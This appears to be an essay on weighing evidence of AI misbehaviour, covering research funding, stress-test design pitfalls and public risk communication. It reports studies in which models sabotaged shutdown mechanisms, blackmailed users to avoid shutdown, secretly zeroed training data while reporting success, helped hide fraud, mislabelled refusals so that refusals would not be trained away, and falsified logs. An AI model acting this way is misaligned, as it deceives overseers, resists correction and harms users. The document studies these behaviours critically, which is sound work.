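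Punitive damages could also distort what companies fix. When a reader worried that they would only discourage small incidents, Weil agreed that companies might eliminate the warning shots while doing little about the catastrophic risk. In the drug trial, a developer might train the system never to deceive recruits but leave it willing to deceive its overseers. Weil would therefore set high damages only where the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That condition is right in principle, but to apply it, a court would need to know a lot about how training generalises.

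In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues for making liability central, while Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think it should mostly fill gaps until regulators can act. The disagreement depends partly on how common warning shots are. Weil concedes that if they turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve AI systems in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

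## Which evidence should steer research?

Estimating Weil's ratio of warning shots to catastrophes would compete with many other research projects for people and money. The evidence needed to choose between projects depends on the group's goal. A group deciding whether to start a new line of work mainly needs to know that a failure can happen, while one ranking known problems by the harm they do today needs prevalence estimates. A group preparing for models that don't exist yet needs trends, worst cases and some understanding of what causes a failure, because nobody can sample a future model's sessions.

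An existence proof is often enough to justify starting a line of research because the first step is cheap. If a three-month follow-up costs $100,000 and has a 5% chance of preventing $5 million of harm, it prevents $250,000 of harm on average. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) accept that evidence of what a model does in one test can justify monitoring and further research. They think the case for restricting a model's use is stronger with evidence that the behaviour causes harm in plausible settings. They also want experiments that test what causes the behaviour before anyone makes claims about a model's intentions.

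The cause of a model's behaviour determines what researchers should work on next. In one set of tests, models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, which looked like self-preservation. According to Gupta and colleagues, a later investigation traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. The original result was still a good reason to investigate, but a group that had started a five-year programme on self-preservation without investigating first might have spent most of its money on the wrong problem.

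### Who else is working on it?

Multiplying a fault's rate by its average harm shows how much damage it does today, but not how much of that damage a researcher could prevent. Suppose false claims of finished work cost a developer's customers $10 million a year. Customers complain and some leave, so the developer's engineers will remove 95% of the harm without outside help. A safety researcher who joined them could prevent at most the remaining $500,000 a year. The researcher could prevent up to four times as much by working on a rare failure that has an expected loss of $2 million a year, if no customer has seen it and no engineer is working on it.

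Companies notice frequent faults and have commercial reasons to fix them, but they lose no customers over a failure that hasn't happened yet. This is a good argument for giving rare, severe failures more weight than their present rate suggests.

There are exceptions in both directions. A company may leave a frequent fault alone if customers can't see it or if they like it, as some people like a model that flatters them. And an alarming test can get a rare failure fixed. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes experiments from the year before in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on this behaviour in the original tests.

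### Do the failures matter anywhere else?

Anyone who searches hard enough will find some failure, but it may never matter outside the test that produced it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Funders withdrew after he published his results.

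Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think much of the research on scheming repeats these mistakes. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models as if they had human intentions. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 pretended to be blind while trying to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

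They also suggest a useful control for shutdown tests. A model told to finish some maths problems at all costs, and also to shut itself down, may do either. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, may also recommend either, but nobody would consider that dangerous. If models waver equally often in both tests, researchers should work on how models handle contradictory instructions before self-preservation.

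Controls matter less for red-teaming, where one violation refutes a claim that a model always follows its published rules, however contrived the scenario.

Some people argue that the stakes justify acting on weak evidence. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harms were apparent. Summerfield and colleagues reply that people who let the importance of a conclusion affect their assessment of the evidence are prone to groupthink. Keeping the decision to act separate from the description of the evidence addresses both concerns. A funder can reasonably pay for work on a failure that has a 5% chance of being real, as long as nobody describes the failure as established.

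The tests may also be more realistic than they look. *AIs will be used in “unhinged” configurations* lists real deployments with features that critics object to in tests. Programmers leave coding agents running unsupervised overnight in a loop that repeats the same instruction until the task is done. During ordinary coding work at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 set a variable whose name contained a warning that anyone who misused it would be fired. Such cases are, according to the post, more relevant to accidents than to misalignment. Still, they show that pressure and a lack of supervision also occur in real use.

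There is also some direct evidence from real use. Among more than 183,000 transcripts from X, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Some involved behaviours that researchers had previously reported only from experiments, which is a good answer to the objection that these behaviours matter only in the laboratory. The monthly count of incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase, though growing use of agents might.

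### How a search can mislead the searcher

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi and colleagues tried to meet several of these criticisms. Misbehaviour was so rare at first that they had to alter their scenarios to draw it out. Sometimes a couple of changes were enough, but in other cases they tried about a dozen or rewrote large parts. This risks *circular analysis*, using the same results both to choose a test and to draw conclusions from it.

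Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs whether or not anyone threatens to replace it. Researchers write 20 versions of a scenario that includes a threat, run each version 10 times and keep the one with the most failures. That version has about a 77% chance of showing at least 3 failures in 10 by luck alone. They then delete the threat, run the scenario again and see about 1 failure in 10. Rerunning the version with the threat would also have given about 1 in 10, so the drop doesn't show that the threat had tripled the failure rate. This is *regression to the mean*, in which results chosen for being extreme are usually less extreme when measured again.

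Running both versions again would expose that mistake, but not a subtler one. Suppose that 1 wording in 20 makes the model misbehave 30% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the threat, and the other 19 never do. The researchers search with the threat included until they find a wording that works. Deleting the threat creates a new wording, which has a 1 in 20 chance of working, so the rate will probably fall from 30% to zero. If they had searched without a threat and then added one, the threat would probably have appeared to make the model safer.

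To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues judged each alteration by its effect across random combinations of settings and randomly chosen models, rather than tuning the scenarios to the combination they most expected to cause trouble. This makes their comparisons more believable, but they accept that the results may not carry over to more natural situations, because they still built the scenarios to draw out misbehaviour.

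### Which features change behaviour?

The study covered 23 models and 11 scenarios. In one scenario, a model sorting a chief executive's messages could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the model. In another, a spam filter could discard an AI-related security alert.

Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of the scenarios independently. Six were *strategic*, meaning they should matter to a model pursuing a goal, such as whether someone threatened to replace it and whether its misbehaviour would work. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. They registered their plan in advance, collected 628,653 runs and measured each feature's effect on the odds of misbehaviour. A rise from 1% to 2% therefore counts about the same as a rise from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds.

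- Four features had the largest effects: giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with what people wanted, telling the model to avoid actions people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. Where goals and goal conflicts had a clear effect, it was an increase in misbehaviour 92% of the time.
- Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence against the idea that models were calculating consequences, although the scenarios mentioned this feature less prominently than threats or conflicts.
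- Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal shares of the behaviour, and the strategic share didn't clearly rise or fall as models became more capable.
- More capable models were more sensitive to goal conflict. Part of this trend may be harmless. In one scenario, recent Claude models counted as misbehaving because they held back an urgent email about a purchase, often to ask the user for clarification.

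The study gives researchers a reason to track goal conflict in newer models, since the latest it tested were from the generation of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It also suggests testing plain instructions early, because they are easy to try and had large effects.

The study's overall rates are much less useful. Models misbehaved in 21% of all runs, but the researchers ran some combinations of model and scenario far more often than others. GPT-5 failed in 30% of runs of one scenario and in none of 5,309 runs of the other ten, so its overall rate of 9% mainly reflects how often the researchers ran that one scenario. Confusion about the task may also explain some of those failures. Such figures are therefore a poor basis for funders to rank present harms.

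### Four case studies

Lynch and colleagues invented many situations in which an agent might do harm, used Anthropic's Petri tool to simulate them, and read the transcripts for striking failures. For three of the four failures they reported, they then ran a fixed scenario 20 times on each model, and they studied the fourth, mislabelling, in a separate experiment.

| Case | What happened in the simulation | How often |
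|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training experiment, secretly replaced its data with zeros and reported success | 11 of 20 runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1 of 20 for Kimi K2.6, none for ten other models |
| Assisting fraud | GPT-5.5 helped a founder hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors | Models tampered with records in anything from 0 to 20 of 20 runs; GPT-5.5 did so in 13 |
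| Mislabelling | Claude models labelled another model's refusal as compliance so that developers wouldn't train such refusals away | Up to 86% of 90 calls per model |
| Coaching a whistleblower | Claude Opus 4.5 gave a hesitant employee evidence and wording for raising a safety concern outside the company | No rate for coaching; models leaked information themselves in 0 to 3 of 20 runs |

Twenty runs per model are enough to show that a failure wasn't a fluke, but too few to rank the models. A model that never sabotaged the experiment in 20 runs could still do so up to about 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. Lynch and colleagues also developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models may have done well only because nobody looked for a version that would make them fail. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it might be in a test, which makes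 its sabotage rate harder to interpret.

The paper gives no rate for coaching because there was no reliable automated judge for it. The model had shared facts, expressed sympathy and offered help, and each step looked reasonable by itself. Leaving the rate out was right, because a precise count from an unreliable judge could mislead people more than no count.

The mislabelling case is the strongest guide to what to work on, because it includes a controlled experiment. AI judges labelled 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls when told that developers would use this label to train refusals away, and in 3.3% when told that they would penalise the "compliant" label instead. The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the stated use of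 the labels must have caused the difference.

That finding justifies working on fixes now, especially as developers already use AI judges in training and monitoring. Lynch and colleagues tried two fixes, which helped only partly. Stricter labelling rules cut Claude Mythos Preview's errors from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused to choose. Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls when judges worked under the original rules with an explicit option to decline. Models from other companies made far fewer errors in the original experiment, but the transcripts concerned AI welfare and surveillance, which Claude models may be especially inclined to care about.

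The other three cases justify building better tests before concluding which models are worst. Lynch and colleagues propose fixed scenarios that different groups can share and that favour no developer. An open-ended search like theirs can find failures that nobody would have put on a list of 12 features, and a design like *Propensity Inference* could then help show what makes those failures more likely.

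### When is it worth measuring the rate?

A funder choosing between projects should pay for a prevalence study only if the result could change the choice. Suppose a coding agent runs 10 million sessions a year, and the funder can afford one project. Project A would prevent $3 million of harm a year from a fault whose rate is already well known. Project B would stop the agent from falsifying logs. Each falsified log costs $2,000 to correct, and experts think the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 25 falsified logs per 100,000 sessions.

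| Falsified logs per 100,000 sessions | Falsified logs per year | Harm that Project B would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $200,000 |
| 25 | 2,500 | $5 million |

On average, Project B would prevent $2.6 million of harm, so without more evidence the funder should choose Project A. Checking 100,000 random sessions would find about 1 falsified log if the rate is low and about 25 if it is high, so the check would almost certainly show which rate is correct. If the rate is high, the funder would switch to Project B and prevent an extra $2 million of harm. There is a 50% chance of this, so the study is worth about $1 million.

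Now suppose the alternative to Project A is Project C, which would stop future agents from secretly sabotaging research. The funder expects it to prevent $20 million of harm. If a study found no sabotage by today's agents, the funder would lower that estimate only to $10 million, because today's agents may lack the necessary ability. The funder would choose Project C over Project A either way, so the prevalence study has no value for this choice.

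An experiment on causes could still be valuable. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the next training method will produce agents that sabotage research. Project C would prevent $40 million of harm if it does and none if it doesn't. If an experiment could show which is true, the funder could switch to Project A if the method won't produce such agents, preventing $3 million of harm instead of none. The experiment is therefore worth $1.5 million on average.

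Researchers already have some evidence of this kind. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reports that training environments used for real products have led to severe misalignment when models learned to *reward hack*, or get high scores by cheating. A developer can check for reward hacking during its next training run, even if customers have never seen the misalignment it might cause.

The weakest part of the case for Project C is the $20 million, which nobody can measure. Summerfield and colleagues warn that researchers worried about AI may be prone to over-interpret signs of rogue behaviour, and the same worry could inflate an estimate of future harm. Before paying for Project C, the funder could ask the project's researchers to write down which experimental results would make them abandon it.

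## What should the public be told?

Unlike funders, who can question researchers at length before paying for a project, most people will hear only one or two sentences about an AI test. Which sentences would help them depends on what they have to decide.

One demonstrated case is enough to justify warning people about a hazard. If an office agent has deleted one company's backups, every other company that uses it should hear about it the same day, because each can check the agent's permissions before anyone has estimated how often such deletions happen.

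People deciding how to use a product need a prevalence estimate for tasks like theirs, and some idea of how bad a failure would be and whether they would notice it. An average over all users can be useless to them. If a chatbot gets 1 in 50 questions about drug doses wrong and 1 in 5,000 other questions wrong, someone with a question about doses needs the first figure.

Nobody can measure how often future systems will fail, because nobody has used them yet. Voters choosing rules for those systems need to know how severe the harm could be, based on worst-case evidence, what the trend is from one model to the next, and how little anyone knows. For systems already in use, voters also need the total number of failures, not just the rate. If an agent fails in 3 of every 100,000 sessions, a person who runs 500 sessions a year has a 1.5% chance of a failure that year, which many people would accept.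 Across 10 billion sessions, the agent would fail 300,000 times.

### Hazard, risk and bacon

A *hazard* is anything that can cause harm. The *risk* from it also depends on how much of it people encounter, how likely harm is at that level, and how bad the harm would be.

In October 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified processed meat such as bacon and ham as carcinogenic to humans. It joined tobacco and asbestos in Group 1. The Telegraph reported that processed meat "ranks alongside smoking as major cause of cancer", according to news reports collected in *Communicating Risk Regarding Food Consumption*. BBC News also mentioned the shared category, but added that a bacon sandwich is not as bad as smoking. A WHO spokesman told The Irish Times that people had misinterpreted the message.

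The groups reflect how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer. They don't measure how likely cancer is at a particular level of exposure, as WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) explains. Something that certainly causes a few cancers therefore ranks above something that probably causes many.

IARC (2015) reported that each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%. This is a *relative* risk, which means little unless readers know how common the cancer already is. In rich countries, very roughly 5 in 100 people develop colorectal cancer during their lives. If 5 in 100 people who eat no processed meat developed it, 5.9 in 100 people who eat 50 grams a day would, an *absolute* increase of about 1 in 100. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 20, according to The Nutrition Source's *WHO report says eating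 processed meat is carcinogenic*. If 1 in 100 non-smokers got lung cancer, about 20 in 100 smokers would, an absolute increase of about 19 in 100.

IARC called the risk to an individual small but considered it important for public health, because so many people eat processed meat. With the same starting figure, 10 million people eating 50 grams a day would have about 90,000 extra cases over their lifetimes.

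Likewise, the hypothetical coding agent's 40 falsified logs in the stress test show that the agent is a hazard, but not how large the risk to customers is. Relative risks are also as easy to misread for AI as for bacon. "The new model deceives users three times as often" could mean a rise from 1 in 100 conversations to 3 in 100, or from 1 in a million to 3 in a million.

### Which numbers do people understand?

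A *natural frequency* is a count out of a stated number, such as "1 in 5 people". *Communicating with Patients about Harms and Risks* credits the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer with showing that people find this much easier to understand than "a 20% chance". *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a medical review, agrees and adds that a natural frequency specifies which group the number describes. According to the review, even children can combine probabilities correctly when given natural frequencies, though they fail with the equivalent conditional probabilities.

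Claims about monitoring are much easier to understand as counts than as percentages. Suppose 0.01% of an agent's sessions contain a false log, and a monitor flags 80% of those sessions and 0.1% of honest ones. Few people could tell from these percentages how many alerts are real. In counts, 10 out of 100,000 sessions contain a false log, and the monitor flags 8 of them. It also flags about 100 honest sessions, so only 8 of about 108 alerts are real.

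Many AI failures are so rare that stating their frequency takes a large denominator. In *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients*, 61% to 65% of cancer patients understood frequencies with small denominators, such as 1 in 5, but only 36% said they understood ones with large denominators. In an experiment in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people were asked to repeat the risk of death they had just read. The odds of a correct answer were about three times as high when the risk was 2% as when it was 0.01%. "3 in 100,000 sessions" is therefore likely to confuse many people. It may help to add that someone who uses the agent ten times every working day would get a false log about once in 13 years.

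People also want to know where a number comes from. In *Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side‐effects information*, Australians discussing medicine leaflets asked how many people the tests had covered, and one doubted that results from 1,000 people could apply to millions. People could reasonably have the same doubt about AI tests.

### What does "low" mean?

Developers often give the public a word instead of a number. The best evidence on how people read such words comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns probability ranges to certain phrases, so "very likely" means above 90% and "unlikely" means below 33%.

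*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study of almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. Each person read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each one was meant to convey. One group saw the sentences as published, with the table defining their probability phrases. The other saw the numerical range beside each phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

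In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the scientists had intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of people interpreted the phrases as the IPCC did, and 40% did when the numbers were included. The improvement was largest for the most extreme phrases, for which the share of correct readings doubled. So a table of definitions isn't enough, and many people still misread a phrase even when the number is printed next to it.

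Budescu and his colleagues also set new ranges for the four phrases based on Americans' everyday understanding of them, then checked those ranges against answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of those answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Budescu recommends using ranges that match ordinary usage and always printing them beside the words.

AI risk ratings are harder for the public to interpret than the IPCC's phrases, which have defined numerical ranges. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported, the public had no such range to consult. The climate studies didn't test the word "low", but if people also read it as closer to 50% than intended, some will think a company is admitting to a 20% chance of catastrophe when it means less than 1%. Others will take "low" to mean they can ignore the risk.

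A single number could suggest precision the company doesn't have, so it can give a range instead. A range such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 over the next year" would show people that the company doesn't know the risk to within a factor of 100, which the word "low" conceals. The rating should also specify the outcome, the period and the models it covers.

### Do warnings about AI help?

Recent experiments suggest that warnings can change people's opinion of a chatbot without helping them use it better. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the standard disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" or a set of cards about specific risks. Each card showed an unsuitable answer to a health question and explained what was wrong with it.

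People who saw the cards rated their trust in AI for health information at 2.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 for people who saw only the disclaimer. But they were no more confident about deciding when to rely on it (3.85 against 3.97, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Each example on the cards showed only that a failure was possible. The examples may have convinced people that chatbots go wrong without helping them judge which questions were risky. The cards did reduce people's preference for AI over ordinary web search for medical questions, though not for emotional companionship.

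In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel they'd had. The chatbot was instructed to take their side. A banner saying the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with people even when they were wrong slightly reduced trust, but left people about as sure they were in the right and no more willing to repair the relationship. Warning users about flattery is therefore a poor substitute for training a model not to flatter them.

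Warnings about particular answers look more promising. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appear during a chat and found that they made people more cautious about individual answers while leaving overall trust largely intact. But an answer without a warning may seem more trustworthy. If the system missed half the errors, users might believe those errors more readily than they would with no warnings at all.

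### Should the worst case come first?

The best argument against leading with worst cases is that they can make rare failures seem common. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a tendency called the *availability heuristic*. A story about an agent blackmailing its user is much easier to remember than the many sessions in which it tidied a spreadsheet. Someone who has read only about stress tests may therefore give up a tool that would have helped them, or use it for a year without trouble and then ignore the next warning, even if it concerns a common problem. Short news stories can easily leave out details that would correct readers' impression of the risk, such as how the testers chose the scenarios.

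Some campaigners rely on this heuristic. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend building public pressure for AI regulation with vivid stories of present harm, "regardless of how common they may be". They acknowledge that Adam Raine's death may lead people to think such cases are more common than they are. Such stories might work for a campaign, but they don't help a parent judge the risk to their own child.

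The case against leading with low rates is that a rate describes past use of an existing model, while the public must decide about the next one. In OpenAI's published figures, the rate of lying about tools roughly tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A rate also leaves out severity, and ordinary samples miss the rarest disasters, so people who wait for those to show up will be too late to prevent the first ones. Companies have a commercial reason to prefer the reassuring figure. "99.997% of sessions are honest" can mislead people as badly as "the AI lies 40% of the time", and it gives them no reason to ask for safeguards.

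I think both arguments are right about different decisions.

People choosing an AI tool to use today mostly need to know how often it fails, while those voting on rules for next year's models mostly need to know the worst case and the trend.

A separate complaint, made in a *Nature* editorial, is that talk of extreme risks distracts people from present harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes the editorial and asks why people shouldn't care about both. The evidence so far suggests that they can. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that doomsday stories made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that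 such stories might still divert funders and regulators. The experiments also don't answer the argument about memory, because people can worry about the right things and still misjudge how often their own assistant fails.

Alarming material changes some opinions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, but their views on losing control of AI did not clearly change. At a Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70% among 89 attendees. They had chosen to attend, so they may differ from the general public. Neither result shows whether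 people's views became more accurate.

Warnings about extinction may not even be effective for campaigners. Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages were most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

None of these experiments tested whether people mistake a stress-test result for the rate in ordinary use, which is the mistake that matters most here. Researchers could easily test this by telling half their participants that an agent falsified its log in 40 of 100 scenarios designed to provoke falsification, telling the other half the same thing plus the rate in ordinary use, and asking both groups how often they would expect a false log in their own work.

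### One finding, told in full

A newspaper could report the invented log-falsifying agent under the headline "AI fakes its records in 40% of tests". That would be accurate, but many readers would come away with the wrong idea. A full public statement might read:

> A coding agent falsified the log of its own work in 40 of 100 tests designed to provoke it, and in 3 of 100,000 ordinary customer sessions. In one test, the task was impossible and the manager would read only the log. Nobody has measured how often customers create such situations, so the test result does not show how often the agent fails in normal work. The customer sessions were a random sample of last month's use, and the true rate could be anywhere from just under 1 to about 9 in 100,000, or higher if reviewers missed some false logs. At the measured rate, a person who uses the agent ten times every working day would get a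 false log about once in 13 years, and a thousand such people would get about 75 a year. Customers who often set impossible tasks should expect more. A false log typically costs $2,000 to correct, but one that hid a dangerous fault could cost millions of dollars or injure someone. The developer does not know whether the agent recognised the tests and behaved differently because of it, or how the next version will behave. It will repeat both checks before releasing that version. Until then, customers should check the agent's work themselves before relying on its log.

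Both figures are in the first sentence because many people will read nothing else. The counts are there for reporters to copy, because reporters may otherwise convert them into percentages. In *Words and numbers*, 36% of journalism students preferred percentages for describing risk, twice the share among medical students.

If the developer had never checked ordinary sessions, the first sentence should say that nobody knows how often the agent falsifies logs in normal use. Otherwise, many readers would assume the rate was 40%.
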